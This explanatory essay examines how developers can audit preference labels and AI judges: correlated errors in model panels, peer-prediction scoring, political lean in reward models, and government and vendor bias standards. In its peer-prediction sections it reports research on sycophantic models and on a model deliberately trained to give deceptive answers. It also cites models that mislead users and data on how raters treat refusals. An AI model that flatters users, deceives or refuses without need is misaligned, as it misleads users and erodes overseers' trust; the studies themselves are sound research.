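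*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* gives a reason to use these models even when errors are not independent. In its simulations, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but they were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as always correct. By analogy, a developer might do better to model everyone's errors, including the auditor's, than to treat the auditor's verdicts as the truth. This comparison assumes that the tests detect the disease, however imperfectly, so it gives little help to a developer who suspects that the raters' agreement reflects something other than the value they were asked to judge.

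### Condorcet's jury theorem and panels of models

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of larger panels. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and they vote independently, a larger panel is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote. As the panel grows, the probability approaches certainty. Raters with a shared opinion gain far less from voting, even if each of them is just as accurate:

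| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 78% | 70% |
| 9 | 84% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 70% |

In the last column, voting removes the raters' random departures from the common opinion, so the majority almost always matches it. Because that opinion is correct for only 70 per cent of pairs, adding raters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 70 per cent.

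By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 34 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a majority of nine is right about 16 per cent of the time, and larger panels do worse. Condorcet's result therefore depends on both assumptions behind latent-class models.

Developers now often use panels of language models as judges, and researchers have measured how much independence these panels have. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. If $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is worth

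$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items, barely more than the best single model (71.8 per cent). Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

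The models' errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. Combining the panel's answers with Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7 per cent of the items right, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with fixed correct answers. The nine judges were again equivalent to about two independent votes. The panel was right on 92.7 per cent of pairs, the best single model on 95.5, and independent judges would have reached an estimated 99.5. Newer models may behave differently.

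Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as the models. This doesn't show that people's value judgements are fairly independent, because the correct answers in the sentence tasks were themselves majority verdicts, as in Wen and colleagues' test of helpfulness. The method therefore can't reveal errors that most people share.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found further signs that models agree for reasons unrelated to truth. They showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D for each. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance (Cohen's kappa reached 0.35, where 0 is chance level). When models agree on a question that does have an answer, the same shared tendencies could explain part of that agreement.

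If a developer asks one language model the same question several times, the answers are far from independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgements of the same item in every model and prompt it examined. It shows that these correlations make the standard latent-class model's estimates biased and overconfident, and it proposes adding a term to account for them. Adding this term still can't reveal a mistake that the language model makes every time.

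*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data and methods, so their errors could be related in any way. Without that assumption, the analyst can calculate only a range of possible error rates. The auditor of 1,000 labels is in the same position and could narrow the range only by assuming something about the judges.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines the useful kind of diversity as weak correlation between errors. This differs from a wide spread of opinions, which people sometimes look for when they want a varied panel. Two careful raters whose errors are unrelated may agree on almost everything, and frequent disagreement can come from both raters being careless. The varied interests that Antony recommends help only if they lead people to make different mistakes.

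### Paying people for honest answers

Peer prediction is meant to change what raters report, whereas the methods so far take the labels as given. It pays each rater according to how her answers relate to other raters' answers. The payments are designed so that a rater expects to earn most by reporting her real view. Paying for simple agreement would encourage her to guess what the majority will say.

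Drazen Prelec published one of the best-known schemes, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, and she loses points if her prediction is inaccurate. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the score for a rater who gives answer $k$:

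$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this rater's prediction. The first part rewards answers that are more common than predicted. The second part is zero when her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The number $\alpha$ sets how much predictions count.

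Honesty is rewarded because people's own views are evidence about other people's. Suppose raters think it equally likely, before considering their own view, that 60 per cent or 30 per cent of people prefer the list of ways to discipline a pet. By Bayes' theorem, a rater who prefers the list then thinks 60 per cent is twice as likely as 30 per cent, so she predicts that 50 per cent of raters will choose the list. A rater who prefers the gentler answer reasons the same way and predicts 41 per cent.

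If everyone else is honest, the first part of the score is:

| Answer given | If 60% prefer the list | If 30% prefer the list |
|---|---|---|
| The list | +0.26 | −0.37 |
| The gentler answer | −0.29 | +0.22 |

The rater who prefers the list gives the first column a weight of two thirds. She expects to earn about 0.05 by reporting her preference and to lose about 0.12 by choosing the gentler answer. The rater who prefers the gentler answer expects to earn about 0.03 by reporting honestly and to lose about 0.14 by choosing the list. Both expect to do best by reporting what they think, even though they disagree.

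This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is better. Even if it is wrong to hit dogs, the scheme pays the first rater to say honestly that she prefers the list. If she dislikes answers in dialect, it pays her to report that too. The scheme can therefore make labels more faithful to raters' values, for instance by discouraging raters from giving the answer they think the company wants, but it can't make those values more accurate. The mirror image also reappears, because raters would earn the same scores if they all reversed their answers and predictions and expected one another to do so.

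### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and two colleagues later adapted the idea to find correct answers. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80 per cent of people wrongly say yes and expect 95 per cent to agree with them. The other 20 per cent know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80 per cent to say yes. On average, people predict that 8 per cent will say no. Since 20 per cent do, the rule correctly selects "no".

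This might work for values if a few people in a prejudiced society see that a practice is unjust and know that most others don't. But people with eccentric or cruel views also know that they are outnumbered. If 20 per cent of raters enjoyed advice about hurting animals, and the numbers were otherwise the same as in the Philadelphia example, the rule would select their answer. The proof that the rule works assumes that some respondents have access to the correct answer and that people's predictions are unbiased. When a value is disputed, an auditor is trying to find out whether the minority has that access.

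The rule was also unreliable when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested it on language models. They asked five models 35 difficult yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Single answers were right only 10 to 28 per cent of the time, depending on the model, whereas guessing would be right half the time. The surprisingly popular rule, applied to each model's repeated answers, was right 8 to 29 per cent of the time. According to the main text, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer gave 80 per cent accuracy on these questions, but according to an appendix, the rule brought large gains. The results for individual models support the main text. On the other datasets, the opposite of the rule's answer did no better than chance, so a developer couldn't reverse the rule everywhere.

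### Training language models with peer prediction

Peer prediction has worked better for training models to be honest. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward a model when its answer helps a third model, called the expert, predict a second model's answer. If the expert gives the second model's answer a probability of 0.2 before reading the first model's answer and 0.5 afterwards, the first model's reward is $\ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.92. A made-up answer usually helps less because it gives the expert little information about the other models' answers.

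Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. They prove a weaker version for large groups of models whose beliefs differ. Their theorems don't cover models that coordinate their lies, a case they list as an open problem.

The main peer prediction experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters that had first been trained to give deceptive answers. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters, restored most of the accuracy it had lost. This worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. In other tests, ordinary model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was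 more than a hundredfold.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of answers from one model and scored them against one another. After training without the correct answers, the model changed 4 per cent of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

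The theory of honest reporting may not explain this success. Mytsyk and colleagues tested a variant called Robust BTS, which also makes honesty a best response when others are honest, but it didn't reduce sycophancy. A simpler scheme that rewards rarer answers more did. They suggest that this larger reward is what reduces sycophancy, but call this a conjecture because they tested only four schemes on one dataset.

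Both experiments improved accuracy because the models had already learned many of the correct answers and had an incentive not to give them. Mytsyk and colleagues say that their method targets the model's belief, not the truth. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so a firmly held false belief will appear in nearly all of them. If a model has learned that dialect makes advice worse, training it to be honest may only make it express that belief more consistently.

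### Evidence that errors have different causes

Agreement is better evidence of truth when the people who agree are unlikely to have made the same mistake for the same reason. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that analysts use knowledge of how medical tests work to decide which ones are likely to share errors. An X-ray and a blood test can both be wrong, but a misleading shadow on the X-ray doesn't alter the blood sample. To defend a latent-class model of value judgements, a developer would need similar evidence about how raters reach their verdicts.

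A developer can gather some of this evidence by investigating what caused a judgement, which doesn't require knowing whether the judgement is true. Suppose the developer rewrites the 300 dialect answers in standard English without changing the advice. If most raters then switch to the answer they had rejected, their earlier agreement came from a shared reaction to dialect, and the developer no longer has to count it as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about the advice.

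The developer could also recruit people who formed their views in different circumstances. If shepherds, city dog owners and people who have never kept a pet all reject the list, and they come from several countries with different religious and legal traditions, a single local custom is unlikely to explain their agreement. The developer should also ask for their reasons, since people from different countries may have learned the same opinion from the same films and websites. If the shepherds say that hitting makes a dog useless for work, while the others object to the pain, the groups reached the verdict in different ways, but the shepherds' agreement is then no evidence that the pain itself is wrong.

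If such tests showed that raters' errors had largely separate causes, agreement between raters would deserve much more weight than the sceptic gives it. The hardest shared causes to rule out are those that affect everyone, such as the evolutionary influences that Street describes. Language models could also learn the resulting mistakes from human writing.

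## Whether accuracy on facts is evidence of accuracy on values

Raters who agree may all be making the same mistake, and an auditor has nothing outside human judgement to check their value judgements against. Factual judgements can be checked against measurements, records and proofs, so a developer could test raters or reward models on facts and give more weight to the value judgements of those that do well. This would make an audit of values somewhat more independent, but only if people and models that are accurate about facts also tend to be accurate about values.

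### Splitting a judgement about the minimum wage

Many labels depend on both facts and values. Suppose a user asks whether a city should raise its minimum wage, and the answer is yes, because 100,000 workers would each gain $2,000 a year while 5,000 would lose their jobs. A rater who marks this answer down may doubt the figures, or may accept them but think the raise isn't worth 5,000 jobs.

Suppose each lost job costs the worker $30,000 a year. The gains then come to $200 million and the losses to $150 million. Let $w$ be how much more a dollar matters when someone loses it along with a job than when someone gains it in a pay rise. A rater who cares only about these two effects will favour the rise if

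$$200 > 150w$$

which means a $w$ below about 1.33. Now suppose a fact check finds that only 2,000 people would lose their jobs. The losses fall to $60 million, and anyone whose $w$ is below about 3.33 will favour the rise.

| Rater's $w$ | Verdict if 5,000 lose their jobs | Verdict if 2,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | For |
| 2 | Against | For |
| 4 | Against | Against |

The fact check changes the second rater's verdict. The first and third raters now accept the same figures but still disagree, and no study of employment will show which value of $w$ is right. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* quotes Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, as saying that on most political questions you have to take the facts and then "add your values on top of them".

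Real judgements rarely split this neatly into facts and values. The calculation leaves out customers who would pay higher prices and people who think a city should not set wages, and leaving them out is itself a value judgement. A word like "exploitative" both describes a wage and condemns it. But a developer can still ask raters to estimate the job losses and give a verdict, then show them the corrected figure to see whose verdicts change.

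### What a rater's score on facts predicts

Let $F$ be a rater's accuracy on factual questions and $V$ her accuracy on value questions, assuming that these have correct answers. The best straight-line prediction of one from the other is

$$\hat V = \mu_V + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_V}{\sigma_F}(F - \mu_F)$$

where $\mu$ stands for the average across raters, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy. Suppose raters get 80 per cent of the factual questions right on average, and both standard deviations are 10 points. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a rater who scores 90 on facts should be 5 points better than average on values. If $\rho$ is zero, her score predicts nothing, and if it is −0.3, she should be 3 points worse.

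The developer can measure $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$, but needs correct answers to value questions to measure the other three quantities. Even a strong correlation might not help much. If the average rater is right about only 40 per cent of disputed values and $\rho$ is 0.5, the rater who scores 90 on facts has an expected accuracy of 45 per cent on values, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

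It seems reasonable to expect some positive correlation, because careful readers who know what a policy would do will make fewer mistakes of every kind. But much of this advantage comes from the factual part of their judgements. In the minimum-wage example, a rater who estimates job losses well will reach the right verdict more often, whatever the correct $w$ is. This doesn't show that her own $w$ is closer to the correct one.

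Street's argument gives a further reason for doubt. If evolution favoured true beliefs about physical dangers but not true values, whatever makes a person accurate about facts could fail to make them accurate about values. Parfit's reply to Street doesn't remove this doubt, because the reply doesn't depend on how well anyone does on a factual test.

### Reward models trained only on facts

It is easier to control what a reward model learns than what a person has learned. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models on facts alone and then examined their political preferences. They started with three Pythia language models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, none of which had learned from preference labels. They used four datasets: science questions (SciQ), claims about people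 and things drawn from Wikipedia (FEVER), questions that tend to elicit false answers from models (TruthfulQA), and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods generated by GPT-4 and Gemini. In each training pair, a true statement served as the preferred answer and a false one as the rejected answer.

These models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. One pair, for example, contrasts a legal requirement for paid family leave with letting employers decide. In 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

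Political content in the training data could have caused this lean, so the researchers searched for it with keywords and checked the results by hand. They found it in about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets, and removed it before training. Style could also have caused the lean. If words such as "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing those words. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to that of the full models.

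This doesn't completely rule out style. The paper's appendix gives ten sample falsehoods from FEVER, and four of them are claims that someone or something is "incapable" of an activity or has "only ever" done one thing. A larger model could learn to treat sweeping or negative claims as likely to be false, however they are worded, while the simple model would detect only particular words.

The fact-trained models leaned left much less than ordinary reward models. Fulay and colleagues also tested three public models trained on standard preference data, all of which leaned left. In a regression that controlled for topic, right-leaning statements scored 0.516 points lower than left-leaning ones with the ordinary models and 0.050 points lower with the fact-trained ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the ordinary models would choose the left-leaning statement 63 per cent of the time and the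 fact-trained ones 51 per cent. The comparison is rough because models trained in different ways may spread their scores differently.

Adding each topic's own coefficient to these figures gives the lean on that topic. Negative numbers favour the left:

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Fact-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
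| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both the ordinary models and the fact-trained ones leaned right on taxes. Animal rights produced one of the strongest leans in the ordinary models and almost none in the fact-trained ones, and the same was true of the minimum wage. Training the second group on facts therefore doesn't seem to have produced much of a position in them on how people should treat animals or on the minimum wage.

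### Three explanations for the lean

One explanation for the left lean is that the models have learned to reward truth, and on certain topics the evidence may favour the factual claims that the left tends to make. The lean would then be accurate rather than a fault. This is plausible for climate change, but harder to believe where a statement mainly expresses a value, since nothing in a science quiz implies that abortion should be legal or illegal. If the models had somehow generalized from factual truth to moral truth, the results would be evidence for the right's view of the death penalty as well as the left's view of unions.

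A second explanation is that the models had already learned to associate factual writing with left-leaning views before they were trained on facts. If careful, factual writing on the internet tends to come from people and institutions with those views, a model trained to reward truth may also reward statements that sound like theirs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that reward models can take on values from their base models in this way.

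The political statements could also be at fault, because GPT-3.5 may write better left-leaning statements than right-leaning ones. In one sample pair, the left-leaning statement wants affordable public transport to reduce congestion and pollution, while the right-leaning one wants minimal investment in public transport and says people should rely on private vehicles. Few conservatives would put their case that way. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements with a small language model, which gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal but the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. They acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out a systematic difference in style.

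Larger models know more facts, but they have also absorbed more associations, so the effect of size doesn't help to separate these explanations. Some changes to the experiment would:

| Change | If the lean follows truth | If it comes from pretraining | If it comes from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from each side write their own statements | It stays | It stays | It shrinks |
| The base model learns from politically balanced text | It stays | It shrinks | It stays |
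| The statements are established facts that are awkward for the left, paired with false claims that suit it | The models favour the facts | The models favour the false claims | It depends on how the statements are written |

All three causes could be at work at once, in which case each change would remove only part of the lean.

The Pythia models are small and date from 2023, so the experiment is worth repeating on newer models. Tests of current chatbots can't replace that experiment. The Washington Post found in June 2026 that most of six leading chatbots still leaned left, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. But companies train these systems on preferences, written rules and much else, so the result doesn't show what learning facts contributed.

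Accuracy on one kind of fact also may not carry over to another kind. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studies how language models represent truth internally, and acknowledges that kinds of truth missing from its datasets may occupy separate parts of a model's representations. If a model can handle two kinds of factual truth separately, a good score on science questions is weak evidence about its moral judgements.

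### Confident and agreeable answers

Factual tests are much more useful for finding biases that lead raters away from the truth. A rater may prefer an answer because it sounds confident or agrees with the user. On questions with known answers, an auditor can measure how many mistakes this causes.

Suppose that each pair contains one correct answer and one incorrect one. When the correct answer is the more confident, a rater chooses it 90 per cent of the time, and when it is the less confident, she chooses it only 60 per cent of the time. Another rater ignores confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer is the more confident, the first rater's accuracy is

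$$0.9p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 + 0.3p$$

She is less accurate than the second rater if $p$ is below two thirds and more accurate if it is above. Her preference for confidence is therefore a reliable guide to the truth only where confidence is a good enough sign of accuracy. If her labels teach a chat model to sound sure of everything, $p$ will fall towards one half and her accuracy towards 75 per cent.

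The same reasoning applies to formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites findings that lists, links, bold text and emojis change how reward models score answers. During scoring, its method adjusts the parts of a reward model that carry several such biases. Language models trained on the resulting labels gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA in three of four settings. This is fairly good evidence that the bias towards formatting had been reducing accuracy, though it concerns reward models rather than raters, and the adjustment may have changed other things.

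Agreeableness can also reduce accuracy. After Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model against sycophancy, it was more accurate under pressure from users. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback misled users even when given innocuous instructions.

For value questions, an auditor can show that agreeableness influenced a label, but not which answer is right. Suppose one user says that smacking a dog is fine, another says that it is cruel, and both ask for an opinion. If a rater prefers the answer that agrees with the user each time, she has endorsed two incompatible views, and at least one of her chosen answers is wrong. An auditor has good reason to distrust both labels. But removing her preference for agreement would leave her own view of smacking dogs, and the factual tests don't show whether that view is correct.

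### A federal order for truth and neutrality

If training on facts makes a model lean politically, a developer may be unable to make it both truthful and neutral. The United States government now asks for both. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319), which President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

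The word "intentionally" reduces the conflict, because a developer who trains only on facts and ends up with a left-leaning model hasn't intended the lean. The model may still fall short of the broader requirement to be neutral.

A fact check can settle some of the order's complaints. For example, historians can confirm that an image model was inaccurate when it changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Whether people have unconscious biases is largely an empirical question, so a model that truthfully reports the research on it could appear to break the neutrality principle. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the order assumes properly designed AI will produce neutral truth. That seems a little strong, since the order also allows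 for uncertainty and for judgements that users can see. But the order doesn't explain how to tell an ideological claim from a factual one.

The rules for carrying out the order leave this open. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and summaries of training and testing. Agencies may also ask for the results of vendors' own bias tests, but the guidance specifies no required test or passing score. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates based on this guidance, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output seems to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased'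 AI*.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other suppliers, objected that similar draft rules from another agency relied on vague standards, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). The alliance also said that language models produce probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and asked that suppliers instead be required to make commercially reasonable efforts.

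### The standards behind tests of political bias

Vendors therefore have to decide what to test for. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions that covers each of 100 topics from five political angles, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The standard is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias), and the worst model tested scored 0.138. The reference answers OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity also scored above 0.

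Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how models answer 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one for the Democratic case on healthcare and one for the Republican case. Its main score, even-handedness, depends on whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 and 94 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

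Requiring a model to give equally strong evidence for opposing views can conflict with accuracy. If ten good studies support one policy and two support its rival, a model can make the two answers match only by leaving out studies or overstating the weaker case. Anthropic also wants its models to be factually accurate, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy. The company acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

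Graders given the same instructions judged even-handedness differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't engage with the request, whereas Claude failed such pairs.

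The Washington Post checked whether each answer contained arguments from the left, the right or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that 80 per cent of ChatGPT's answers had only left-leaning arguments, 17 per cent had both and 3 per cent had only right-leaning ones. For Grok, the figures were 40, 27 and 33 per cent. Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers. ChatGPT's 3 per cent was a single answer, so the Post seems to have asked only about 30 questions, and small differences between chatbots mean little.

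OpenAI, by contrast, estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's covers all responses, most of which aren't about politics, and the tests used different models and standards. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Hall and two co-authors use another standard, whether users themselves perceive a slant.

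An inaccurate model could do well by any of these standards:

| Test | Standard | How an inaccurate model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's guidelines on objectivity | Its errors favour neither side |
| Anthropic | Equal treatment of opposite requests | It invents equally good evidence for both |
| Washington Post | Arguments from both sides | It adds a bad argument for the weaker side |
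| Hall and co-authors | Users perceive no slant | Its users share its mistakes |

These are audits against a stated standard, and they can be useful as long as nobody treats a good score as evidence of truth. Truth and even-handedness conflict less if each applies to a different part of an answer. A model asked about the minimum wage could give the best estimate of job losses, even if that estimate helps one side, and then let the user decide how much those losses matter.

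Someone still has to decide which questions call for both sides. OpenAI treats one-sided coverage as bias only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, and Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Fulay and colleagues found few items with a possible political leaning in their factual data. One asked what is mainly to blame for recent global warming and gave "human actions" as the answer. Climate science can support treating that answer as settled. Fact-checking cannot settle whether a model should present both sides on hitting dogs, because that depends on whether the view that a little pain is justified counts as legitimate.

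## Whether the tools of an audit are independent of what they test

Nobody can closely read 100,000 labels, so auditors use tools. They sort conversations with a list of values, search for patterns with a statistical model, or have a language model read the answers. Each tool reflects the judgements of the people who built it or wrote its training data. The auditor may miss mistakes that those people share with the raters, and may report mistakes that aren't there if those people simply have different values from the raters. Researchers have used such tools on several public datasets and reward models, and some findings depend much more than others on the researchers' own values.

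### Sorting conversations by value

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the human values in preference datasets. To make a list of values, they searched nine academic journals, most of them in philosophy, for the phrase "human value". They labelled each paper they collected with the value it was mainly about, then grouped these values into seven categories, such as "Wisdom/Knowledge" and "Justice/Human & Animal Rights". The list therefore reflects both what academics write about in those journals and the researchers' view of which values belong together.

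Five researchers with expertise in ethics, computing and human–computer interaction then labelled 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They came from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States. After several rounds of discussion, all five labelled the same 200 conversations and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement). Like Röttger's raters with detailed guidelines, they had learned to apply one scheme, so their agreement doesn't show that the scheme is good.

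Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, which they ran on the whole of three datasets. When people checked 500 of its verdicts, they found 84 per cent correct by the same scheme. Some of the results were:

| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information Seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
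| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The chosen and rejected columns are almost identical. If the categories captured what raters preferred, the columns should differ somewhat more. The categories seem to describe a conversation's topic instead. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user argues that he may hit his dog because he owns it, just as he may hit his PlayStation. The assistant replies that hurting dogs is illegal and that there are many reasons to think it wrong. The researchers put this under justice and rights, but they might have put an answer that recommended hitting the dog there too. They put a flippant, sexist answer about making society worse for women under "Civility/Tolerance", and also cited it as an example of an unethical answer that a rater had chosen.

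The classifier's limit of 128 tokens may add to the similarity. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation usually differ only in the assistant's last reply, and in longer conversations the limit may cut off that reply. For the other two datasets, the researchers gave the classifier only one answer per question, so those results can't show a preference between answers.

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets underrepresent justice, rights and well-being. Their count is useful to a developer who wants to know what the conversations are about, but "underrepresent" implies a view about how common these values should be. One of their examples of information seeking, a user asking where to get a flu vaccination, raises no obvious question of justice. They accept that the imbalance won't necessarily make a model perform badly. Their worry that a model trained on so few examples of these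 values will handle medical ethics or law enforcement poorly is plausible and testable.

The count is also uncertain. The researchers hand-labelled 3.1 per cent of their HH-RLHF sample as justice and rights, while the classifier gave that label to 1.8 per cent of the full dataset. The gap is too large to be chance if the sample was random, so either the sample was unrepresentative or the classifier misses many cases.

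### Finding out what raters prefer

An auditor can also derive the categories from the data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, after using a language model to remove questions with objectively correct answers.

They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few features, here about four out of a possible 32. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to stand for something recognizable, such as one answer having emojis and the other having none.

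The network's features have no labels. For each one, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and asked it to describe the difference. GPT-5 mini then read 300 other pairs and recorded which answer fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if these records correlated significantly with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed. The mean correlation was only 0.33, and the researchers recommend treating descriptions as a starting point for reading the data.

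Finally, they estimated how each feature affects the probability that raters choose answer A over answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the feature A has, in standard deviations, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. Including $\ell$ keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for the feature. If $\beta$ is −0.6 for refusing a request, and two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one with one standard deviation more of this feature wins about 35 per cent of the time.

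| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

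LMArena is a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for one. Its users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters prefer them when a request is violent or illegal. A developer who merges the two datasets will therefore train a model on conflicting labels. Readers can accept this finding whatever they think about refusals, since it only describes which answers people chose.

Raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, strongly disliked answers that emphasized sustainability. They seem to have been rejecting irrelevant advice, since the researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75 per cent of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn from these ratings to mark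 down environmental advice where it is relevant.

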